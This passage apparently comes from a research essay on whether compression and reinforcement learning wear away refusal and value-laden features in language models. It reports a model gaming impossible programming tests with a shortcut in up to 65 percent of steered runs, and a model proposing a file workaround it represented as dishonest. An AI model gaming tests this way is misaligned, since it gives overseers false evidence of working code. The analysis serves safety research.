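| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
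| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 |

In the family of six formats whose names start with Q, refusals hardly changed until only three or two bits were left, which is consistent with a shortage of capacity. But AWQ and GPTQ did much more damage at 4 bits than Q2_K did at 2 bits. How a method rounds the weights therefore seems to matter more than how many bits remain, although the two groups also ran on different software.

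Earlier research had found a *refusal direction*, along which a model's activations for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones. Kadadekar also found that in every compressed model examined, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, where 1 would mean no change. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true whether or not the model had lost its refusals.

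These results suggest that the compressed models kept the direction but no longer used it properly, which would be suppression or readout misalignment rather than feature loss. Some doubt remains because cosine similarity ignores length, so a vector that had shrunk to a tenth of its length would still score 1 if it pointed the same way. Also, a single independent researcher ran the study, and the models are small by current standards.

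A model can also recognise harm without refusing. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and that some attacks suppress refusal while leaving the representation of harmfulness in place. The representation of harmfulness matters more than refusal for the question of values.

Prosvirnin and colleagues propose a way to check whether a compressed model still recognizes harmful prompts. Just before the model starts its response, they estimate from its activations which words it is ready to produce. They count how many of these words relate to danger or refusal, both for 313 harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that sound alarming. Their score is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 means the count doesn't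 distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

They applied this to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and found that the effects differed between levels of quantisation. If a compressed model keeps a high score but answers harmful requests, it probably still recognises harm but no longer refuses. A low score is harder to interpret because the list of words includes expressions of refusal, so a model that still recognises harm but is less ready to refuse could also score lower.

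### What pruning removes

Pruning can damage refusals too, but much of the damage may reflect a general breakdown. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an abrupt change in refusals when pruning removed between 30 and 50 percent of the weights. Quantisation to 4 bits preserved refusals better, with coherent refusals in 33.9 percent of cases and incoherent output in only 1.9 percent.

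The same work tested whether refusal depends on a few vulnerable components. In a model that had lost half its weights, the rate of coherent refusals was 32.5 percent after removing the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal, and 32.6 percent after removing random components. Refusal therefore seems to be spread over many parts of the model, which should make it harder for a few new features to displace it.

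The evidence that rare features survive pruning especially well looks weaker than it did at first. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the original model and another on the pruned model. They counted a feature as surviving if its vector in the first autoencoder closely matched a vector in the second.

But the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend heavily on its random starting values. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different starting values, fewer than 4 percent of the features matched. They seem to have used the same starting values when comparing original and pruned models. Training rarely updates the dictionary entry for a rare feature, so two such entries could match only because they started out the same. Repeating the comparison with different starting values would test this explanation.

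Another of their results separates the features in a layer from the model's ability to use them. They took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, and applied it to a version of the model that had lost half its weights. The share of the activations' variance that it failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1 to 2.4 percent. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 64 to about 34,000. The layer still contained most of what the autoencoder could describe, but the model as a whole had almost stopped working. (An average over all activations would barely register the loss of one rare feature.)

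Removing weights can also make a model safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that selects the weights to remove in several rounds. The method reduced the share of unsafe outputs from 22.8 percent to below 2 percent, while a usefulness score fell from 8.07 to about 7. Removing 3 percent of the weights in one pass reduced the usefulness score to 2.70. Because the method selects weights to reduce unsafe behaviour, the results don't show what a general shortage of capacity would do. They do suggest that harmful tendencies are no more resistant to the loss of weights than refusal is.

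### A narrow channel that nobody trained for safety

The compression result that most resembles the hypothesis about values involves a model's input instead of its weights. To save computation, developers can train an encoder to condense a long text into a few vectors, which the language model then processes in place of the text. The encoder has limited room and is trained only to preserve the content well enough to reconstruct the text.

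*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests when the requests were given in this condensed form. The activations for harmful requests also moved away from the refusal direction. The proposed explanation is that training for reconstruction does not reward the encoder for preserving whatever triggers refusals. If so, this case would combine limited capacity with a training objective to which the feature is irrelevant, as the hypothesis about reinforcement learning requires.

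The explanation remains a conjecture, and an encoder with much more room might lose the same information if its training never required keeping it. Adding a signal along the refusal direction to the condensed vectors restored the refusals, so the language model could still refuse, but the encoder had failed to pass on the trigger.

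## How much capacity does outcome-based reinforcement learning take up?

New training can displace old features only if it needs room. Reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics makes models much better at both, but several recent experiments found that most of the improvement can fit into a very small change to the weights.

### Training with thirteen numbers

Fine-tuning often adjusts every weight in a model. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains a small addition to it:

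$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrix $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, where $r$ is the *rank* of the addition. At rank 1, the addition depends on only one direction in its input and changes the output along only one direction. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, rank-1 additions still have about 3 million trainable numbers, because the model has hundreds of matrices and each direction consists of thousands of numbers.

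Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma \left( \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i \right) V^T$$

$V$ contains the two input directions to which the original matrix responds most strongly, $U$ contains the two matching output directions, and $\Sigma$ contains the strengths of those responses. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2×2 matrix. Training sets only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which determine how much each $P_i$ contributes to the change. Many of the model's weight matrices can share the same numbers, so a single number can adjust the whole model.

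They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, using 7,500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The training algorithm, GRPO, scores several answers to each problem and compares the scores. Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent with 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95 percent with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. Overall, it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well.

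The gain on GSM8K is smaller with a different baseline. In a second set-up, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the same model solves 88.2 percent of the problems before reinforcement learning. Training thirteen numbers raises this to 91.8 percent, and training all the model's parameters raises it to 91.7 percent. Much of the jump from 76 percent in the first set-up may therefore come from something like the answer format rather than better reasoning.

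For harder problems, Morris and colleagues report getting 90 percent of the improvement with 1,000 times fewer parameters. The table shows average scores on six sets of maths problems and the share of the full gain calculated from those scores.

| Model | Trained numbers | Average score | Share of the gain from full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
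| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100,352 | 55.0 | 80% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the most from full training, about 22 points, and tiny updates recovered less of that gain than they did in the other 7B model. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, its score rose from 13.3 to 26.7 percent with an update of 392 numbers, but to 40.0 percent with full training. Small updates may therefore be less adequate when there is more to learn, although scores on so few problems are noisy.

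A model can learn to solve maths problems by training just 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. If so, this training mostly makes better use of existing features and needs little room for new ones.

### Qwen and other models

The Qwen models may be unusually easy to improve this way because their pretraining included a lot of similar material. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and that training fewer than five parameters barely improved the Llama models.

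In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models. Training only a few parameters with GRPO greatly improved Qwen models but only slightly improved the general-purpose Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models. Ordinary LoRA still improved the Llama and Mistral models, so they could learn from the reward but needed a larger update.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes reinforcement learning experiments on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, chosen because the Qwen models had already been trained on so much mathematics. Rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on two sets of maths problems, although it trained only 3 million numbers, about 0.04 percent of the model's parameter count, and gave each matrix only one new direction to read from and one to write to. In supervised fine-tuning on larger datasets, however, low-rank adapters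 fell behind full fine-tuning once they had learned a certain amount. The comparison can therefore reveal a shortage of capacity, and it did not reveal one in reinforcement learning.

Tian, Li and Wang (2026) got a different result in *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*. On a set of 500 maths problems, LoRA did worse than full reinforcement learning on all five of their models. The gap was 4 points on the smallest Qwen model, 9 on the two larger ones, and 17 on a Llama model with extra maths training, where LoRA scored about half as high as full reinforcement learning.

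This gap might come from training too few parameters, but the arrangement of those parameters also matters. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another small add-on module, placed alongside part of each layer, scored 68.6 percent, compared with 67.0 for full training. Tian and colleagues also used default learning rates, whereas Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best rate for each method. The two groups disagree mainly about how well LoRA learns in practice. Even the largest add-ons in these experiments are much smaller than the models.

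Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended it to programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a model with ordinary LoRA, then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it. The TinyLoRA version kept 84 to 97 percent of the LoRA model's accuracy, and its update was on average almost 15,000 times more compressible.

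### At most one bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning may need much less capacity than supervised fine-tuning because it gives the model less information to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning on a worked solution trains the model to imitate every token, including details that don't affect whether the answer is right. A pass-or-fail reward only indicates whether the whole attempt succeeded.

Thinking Machines Lab makes this precise for *policy gradient* algorithms, the family that includes GRPO. The update from one attempt is

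$$G = S \cdot A$$

where $S$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the attempt more likely, and $A$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the attempt scored than the others. $S$ depends on the model and the attempt but not on the checker. Everything the update reveals about what the checker rewards is therefore in $A$. If attempts succeed with probability $s$, a pass-or-fail result carries

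$$H(s) = -s \log_2 s - (1-s) \log_2 (1-s)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds 90 percent of the time and 0.08 at 99 percent. A problem that the model always or never solves provides no information.

The number of attempts is therefore an upper limit on how many bits the model can learn about the task in a run. The table compares this limit with the roughly 14 billion bits that a 7-billion-parameter model can store, based on Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter. The last run is hypothetical.

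| Run | Attempts, and so maximum bits | Size as a file | Share of 14 billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Morris and colleagues | 90,000 | 11 kB | 0.0006% |
| MATH, Thinking Machines Lab | 320,000 | 40 kB | 0.002% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 0.67 MB | 0.04% |
| A much longer run | 1 billion | 125 MB | 7% |

The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, comes from 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. The model has far more than 7 billion parameters, so its share is even smaller. Thinking Machines Lab predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results, but did not test this.

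A model can need far less information than the ceiling. Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced GRPO with a search that tries different values for the few trained numbers and counts correct answers. On average over their larger models, the search passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts, while GRPO used 101,000. However, GRPO had improved several of those models only slightly.

As tasks get longer, the reward provides even less information per token. An attempt at a demanding task can run to more than a million tokens, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a pass-or-fail result then provides less than one bit per million tokens generated. Pretraining text provides roughly one bit per token.

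A ceiling of 5.3 million bits could still allow many new features, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against the premise that reinforcement learning demands a lot of capacity. If a model already represents a million features, specifying a new combination of two of them takes about 40 bits. If training used every bit that efficiently, 5.3 million bits would be enough for about 130,000 new combinations. Real training is surely much less efficient, so this is not an estimate of what DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned.

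The ceiling also applies only to information about the reward. The other factor in the update, $S$, depends on every token of the attempt and can change a huge number of weights. Much of that change is noise from which attempts the model happened to sample. This noise carries no information about the task, but it can still damage an unused feature, as in the slow drift that Luo and colleagues observed.

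Some forms of reinforcement learning provide more than one bit per attempt. A checker can give partial credit, and an algorithm can learn from predicting its surroundings as well as from the reward. Developers can also train a model to imitate a stronger one token by token, which gives it much more to learn from.

### What ordinary training changes

TinyLoRA shows how small an update can be, but ordinary reinforcement learning can change every weight and might change far more than necessary.

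Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were unchanged, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

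The changed weights were spread over almost all the matrices. The changes to each matrix had over 99 percent of the maximum rank, so they did not lie along a few directions as LoRA updates do. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same models, which suggests that training did not need the remaining weights.

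In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trace the weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged to rounding. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of that size has no effect. When the researchers repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the models performed the same, but the updates were no longer sparse. A value-laden feature would have a good chance of staying intact if reinforcement learning left most of a network alone, but unchanged bfloat16 weights don't show that it does.

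The sparsity is therefore better evidence that the changes are small than that they are limited to one part of the network. Even a sparse update changes some weights in nearly every matrix, so it could affect almost any feature.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues also measured what models forget. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, using either reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward or supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The reward included no penalty for moving away from the original model. They then tested the model on unrelated skills such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. These skills hardly changed as the model improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, but they declined with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on maths.

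What best predicted forgetting was how much the model's answers on the new task had changed. They measured this with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to answer $y$. It is zero if the two models behave identically. In the language models, a curve based on this quantity explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

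They studied this relationship more closely in a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to label digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit. The divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34 to 58 percent, depending on the measure, so counting changed parameters is a poor way to predict forgetting.

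Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence low because the model learns from its own answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $s$. If it dropped all its wrong answers and kept the relative frequencies of the right ones, the result would be the closest model that is always correct, with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log_2 \frac{1}{s}$$

bits of divergence. (This measures the divergence in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network.) Example answers written by someone else can pull the model much further away, even if they are equally correct. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm. When they fine-tuned the small network on specially constructed labels that kept the divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

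The result makes it more likely that a feature representing harm to people would survive for the same reason, but the tests measured only performance on common skills. A rarely used feature could fade without lowering those scores. If the feature is never active in maths problems, the divergence on those problems also gives no direct information about it. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger divergence leads to more forgetting, but they name limited capacity as one possible explanation.

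### How a small update could still cost capacity

Training only a few numbers could still affect many features. The 13 numbers trained in TinyLoRA control an addition to every matrix it adapts, and that addition generally changes nearly all the matrix's entries, so one number could strengthen many existing features at once.

Reinforcement learning could take capacity from a value-laden feature just by strengthening task features the model already had. If training doubled the length of four of the pentagon's arrows, the fifth arrow's capacity would fall from 0.4 to 0.14, even though its own length and direction hadn't changed. Halving the fifth arrow's length and leaving the other four alone would reduce its capacity by the same amount.

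There is no direct evidence that this happens in language models. If training strengthened task features in all contexts, it would probably also disturb many ordinary skills, and Shenfeld and colleagues found those skills mostly intact. But the extra interference would do more damage to a feature that was already weak.

The experiments with tiny updates also don't show what an unrestricted run does. Zhu and colleagues needed two stages because direct reinforcement learning with TinyLoRA worked less well than imitating a model that had more room to learn. The final improvement may have a compact description even if the original training changed the model much more than that description requires.

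### Harder tasks and longer runs

Most of these runs were short and used problems that the model could already solve fairly often. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the closest model that always answers it correctly has a divergence of 1 bit from the original. The divergence rises to 6.6 bits at a success rate of 1 percent and 10 bits at 0.1 percent. Learning to solve problems that the model rarely solves therefore requires a larger change in behaviour, and perhaps features that pretraining did not provide.

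Developers of the most capable models also train for much longer, and the maximum information a run can provide grows in proportion to the number of attempts. A billion attempts could provide up to a billion bits, which is considerable for a small model but only 0.05 percent of what a trillion-parameter model could store at 2 bits per parameter. The information from reinforcement learning is therefore unlikely to fill a very large model, even in long runs.

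Long runs may be more dangerous because noise accumulates. With Adam, each weight moves by at most about the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which Tian and colleagues used for full reinforcement learning, 10,400 steps in random directions would move a weight by about 0.0001, which is half a percent of a weight of 0.02. A run 100 times as long would change that weight by 5 percent. But if all the steps pointed the same way, even the shorter run could move it by 0.01, half its size.

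These figures are rough, since many small changes to different weights can combine or cancel. They suggest that random drift alone would do little to a feature in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, but might matter in much longer runs.

### Agents whose representations lose dimensions

Older research on reinforcement learning gives more reason for concern. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learned Atari games and simulated movement tasks from scratch. They measured how many dimensions the agents' networks effectively used in the last layer before the output. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the activations, from largest to smallest, the *effective rank* is the smallest $k$ for which

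$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i} \geq 0.99$$

The effective rank tended to fall during training, and poor performance often accompanied the fall.

If a layer's activations collapsed into fewer dimensions, that would be a more serious problem for a value-laden feature than a few new competing features. Total capacity cannot exceed the number of dimensions that the feature vectors span, so the layer would have less capacity to divide among its features, and they would compete more even if training added no new ones.

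In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) found a related decline in agents' networks, which as training progressed became worse at learning to predict new quantities, particularly in games with rare rewards. Gulcehre and colleagues (2022) later found, however, that the link between effective rank and performance depended heavily on training settings such as the learning rate. Moalla and colleagues (2024) observed falling rank and eventual collapse in agents trained with PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that developers also use for language models.

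There are good reasons to doubt that language models would lose rank in the same way. Kumar and colleagues attributed the decline to *bootstrapping*, in which a network learns to predict future reward using its own later predictions as part of the target, so its errors can feed back into its training. GRPO has no network that predicts future reward, so it does not bootstrap.

An agent that almost never receives a reward learns to predict zero nearly everywhere, which takes hardly any features. In GRPO, if every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero, so the reward does not change the model.

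Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes to the weights had nearly full rank. This does not settle the question, because training could change a weight matrix in every direction and still leave the activations with fewer dimensions than before.

Pretraining probably offers the best protection against losing features. Atari agents start with random weights and have no features to preserve, whereas a language model already has a rich set and needs many of them to write any coherent solution. Removing those features would lower the reward. But this protects only the features that help the model write successful solutions, and a representation of harm to people may not be one of them.

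## Are value-laden features rare or irrelevant to reward during reinforcement learning?

Training on mathematics and programming uses many of a model's existing features and will tend to preserve the ones it uses. Whether it preserves a value-laden feature depends on how often that feature is active in the training episodes and whether acting on it earns or loses reward.

### From reconstruction error to reward

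Dropping a feature from the storage network raised the loss in proportion to frequency times importance. Reinforcement learning has no inputs to reconstruct, but a similar product appears if we compare two versions of a model that differ only in whether they act on feature $i$. Their average rewards differ by

$$\Delta J_i = p_i \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[ R_{\text{act}} - R_{\text{ignore}} \mid i \text{ active} \right]$$

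Here $p_i$ is the share of training episodes in which the feature is active, and the expected difference in reward in those episodes replaces importance. Acting on some features makes a model do worse at its task, so this difference can be negative, unlike importance in the toy networks.

The idea of a rare feature translates only loosely to reinforcement learning, because we can count either episodes or tokens. An episode can run to thousands of tokens, and the model computes new activations for each one. Suppose a feature is active in half of all episodes, on 20 of the 20,000 tokens each time. Its frequency is 50 percent by episode and 0.05 percent by token. Reward depends more on the episode frequency, since a single decision can determine the outcome. Features interfere with each other only on tokens where they are active together, so interference depends more on the token frequency.

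Importance also depends on the model's other features. If either of two features is enough to stop a model from deleting a user's files, the model can ignore one without losing reward, but it could lose a lot by ignoring both. As with Shi and colleagues' agents, a model that changes its behaviour also changes which situations it encounters, so a feature's rarity and importance don't stay fixed during training.

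We can also work out how a policy gradient update would move the feature's arrow. If training could adjust the feature vectors directly, as in the feature-reader model of Masip and colleagues, the average change would be

$$\Delta \phi_i = \eta \, \mathbb{E}\left[ A \sum_t f_{i,t} \, g_t \right]$$

where $A$ is the attempt's advantage, $f_{i,t}$ is the feature's value at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the direction in which the activations at that token would have to move to make the attempt more likely. A feature that is never active does not move, as in the original model.

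Training affects an active but irrelevant feature differently in regression and reinforcement learning. In the regression tasks of Masip and colleagues, training reduces any response to such a feature. In reinforcement learning, many aspects of an attempt do not affect its reward. If the feature affects only those aspects, strong and weak responses to it receive the same reward on average, so the reward creates no systematic pressure to reduce the response.

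Training can still change a feature's direction. If training makes the model test its code more often, every feature active at the time shifts slightly towards the direction that leads to testing, so the directions of these features overlap more.

### Four kinds of episode

Consider a model that is solving an integral. The problem involves no bystanders, so a feature for harm to bystanders is never active and receives no gradient of its own. Weight decay and slow drift can still wear it down. (School maths problems about children sharing sweets probably activate some features for people, but not many for harm.)

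Suppose the model is fixing a program that schedules hospital appointments, and the tests check only that the appointments are in the right order. A feature for harm to patients might be active throughout without affecting whether the tests pass. In regression, features that were active but irrelevant to the task lost capacity, so this feature may be more likely to lose capacity than the unused one in the integral problem, although the risk is probably smaller when the model is trained on a reward.

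Other episodes reward a model for understanding people. For example, an agent might have to tidy a folder, with a checker testing that the files the user still needs are there afterwards. A feature that represents what the user wants would help, so training should keep and perhaps strengthen it. But a fraudster also needs to know what a victim wants, so a model can keep this information without being inclined to help. Training preserves that inclination only to the extent that helping increases reward.

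A value-laden feature can also reduce the reward a model earns. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar, et al., 2026) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. One of the tests of the function required a speed that no honest solution could reach. The model could report this, or it could use a fast formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers, which all the test lists happened to contain. It took the shortcut 30 percent of the time. If passing the tests earned reward, a scruple about cheating would lower that reward.

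The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by adding vectors for emotions to its activations, a technique called *steering*. On seven impossible programming tasks of this kind, the model cheated about 65 percent of the time when they suppressed a vector for calm and about 10 percent when they strongly added it. Calm is not a scruple, but these figures allow a rough estimate of how much a feature can affect reward. If every cheat earned a reward of 1 and every honest answer 0, going from suppressed to strongly added calm would lower the average reward by about 0.55 per episode.

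If one training episode in a hundred were impossible in this way, calm would lower the average reward by 0.0055. But if it also raised the success rate in the other 99 by one percentage point, it would add 0.0099, and its overall effect would be positive. (Both proportions are hypothetical.) A feature's chances of surviving training therefore depend on the mix of episodes in which it lowers reward and episodes in which it raises it.

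Even a feature that lowers reward overall need not disappear. Training could instead make it active less often, or change how later layers respond to it. Masip and colleagues note that a feature may keep its capacity when a new task reverses its contribution, because the task still uses the information. A feature for cheating could be useful in the same way, since it identifies the option that earns the reward. The model would then still represent that a solution is dishonest, but this would make the model more likely to choose it.

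Training could similarly weaken a model's refusal direction without changing its harmfulness direction, because the two are separate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that, at the end of a request, a model's activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. When the researchers removed those last few tokens, which belong to the chat format, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused 59 percent of harmful requests instead of 96 percent.

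### Few broad directions or many narrow features?

Which of these cases applies depends on what value-laden features look like in real models. A general direction for good character would be active in almost every conversation, while a feature for one kind of harm to one kind of person might be active once in a million episodes.

To find directions that represent emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. These vectors varied most along two axes. One ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and accounted for 26 percent of the variance. The other roughly measured intensity and accounted for 15 percent. The model therefore represents emotions with a few broad directions and a lot of narrower detail, which accounts for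 the remaining 59 percent.

Some of these vectors fit the definition of a value-laden feature fairly well. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding a "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points, and adding a "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point increase would mean that the model chose an activity about 77 percent of the time instead of half the time.

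The vectors can also respond to unstated danger. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. A "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was life-threatening than when it was safe. If the model had merged harm with visible distress, the vector would not have responded to the dose, because the user showed no distress.

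Character seems to follow a similar pattern. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed a vector for each. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation among these vectors. The largest direction mostly separated roles that resemble the usual helpful assistant from fantastical ones. They repeated the analysis on a version of one model from before instruction training and found nearly identical main directions, so the model probably learned them in pretraining.

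These directions also accounted for 19 to 34 percent of the variance in the models' activations during normal chat. A single feature can have wide effects too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder and found that a "toxic persona" feature was the most effective at steering a model towards misaligned behaviour. In the pretraining text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

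But a broad direction leaves out important details. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, although the models gave more harmful answers as demons. If training preserved only the main axis, a model could represent that it had left the assistant role but not whether it had become an angel or a demon.

Research on moral judgements finds more separate parts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models using moral foundations theory, which divides human moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. They computed a direction for each of five categories and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In every model that had only been pretrained, all five directions separated the relevant posts from the rest. Each score was above 0.55, where 0.5 means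 no separation and 1 means perfect separation, so the separation may sometimes have been weak.

Each of these directions was partly made up of narrower features. In one Llama model, the features for care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 comparisons, steering with just the ten features closest to a moral direction changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire at least as much as steering with the whole direction. A general concern for people may therefore depend on a small number of features, some of which training could lose while others remain. (Answers to a questionnaire are weaker evidence about values than actions are.)

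To measure how much moral directions have in common, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six moral categories in small language models that had only been pretrained. Pairs of these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for concepts unrelated to morality. If each direction consists of a part that all six share and a part of its own at right angles to the rest, the shared part makes up 26 percent of its squared length.

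These models seem to represent morality mostly as several things, with a smaller part shared among them. But the evidence is limited. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples, all written by another language model. Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that the shared part might represent emotional content in general rather than morality.

### How often are they active?

There is much less evidence on how often value-laden features are active. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors respond to whatever the model is currently reading or about to write, and found no lasting emotional state. A vector could therefore be active in many episodes but on only a few tokens in each.

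These vectors are sometimes active during programming tasks. In one long session, activation of the desperation vector rose when the model noted it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. In the tests with impossible requirements, it rose as attempts failed and fell once the model had cheated successfully.

The same researchers also examined transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. Most of the strongest activations occurred where the task called for an emotional tone or the model was reading about an emotional situation, but some seemed to reflect the model's response to the task. For example, a panic vector was active when a user account the model was supposed to change did not exist. An anger vector was active while the model refused to design features that would make children addicted.

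The refusal shows that this model's reinforcement learning included some episodes in which harm to people was relevant. If the checker rewarded refusing, these episodes would strengthen the features involved. A model trained only on mathematics and programming would not receive this reinforcement.

Other evidence suggests that value-laden features can be active when a model considers a questionable shortcut in training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing, has a section on monitoring activations in reinforcement learning transcripts. In one episode from that section, according to the third-party summary *White-Box Interpretability*, a model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active on words such as "dishonest". If the workaround earned reward, the feature was active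 when acting on it would have reduced the model's reward.

None of this evidence shows how common such episodes are. Sofroniew and colleagues looked at the transcripts with the highest activations, and the monitoring described in the summary flagged those in the top 1 percent. Both methods will find striking examples even if the features are almost never active. A random sample would provide an estimate of the frequency. If a feature is active in one episode in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 episodes has a 95 percent chance of including at least one in which it is active.

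In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the usual assistant character when discussing programming, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. Programming therefore uses the broad assistant direction all the time, but may use only a narrow range of it. If the model's position along that direction hardly changes during training, a constant value could be enough for the task, and training would do little to preserve the model's ability to tell one character from another.

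Most likely, broad features of character are active through most of training, while specific concerns about harm are inactive in pure mathematics and occasionally active in programming and agent tasks. Their effect on reward probably varies by task. The hypothesis requires a feature to be always rare and never useful, which seems plausible for some narrow concerns but unlikely for a model's values as a whole.

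### Why breadth protects a feature

A broad direction can add more to the reward than a narrow feature, even if it helps only a little each time. If it raises the reward by 0.001 in half of all episodes, it adds an average of 0.0005 per episode. A narrow feature that raises the reward by 0.05 in one episode in 10,000 adds an average of 0.000005, a hundred times less. In a crowded layer, where common features can push out rare ones, the narrow feature is more likely to be lost.

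A broad direction probably also starts out stronger, because pretraining used it to predict many kinds of text. Wasilewski and colleagues found in their experiments that features with long vectors were much more stable than those with short ones. Removing a broad direction would also disturb behaviour that the reward depends on, because the direction serves many purposes.

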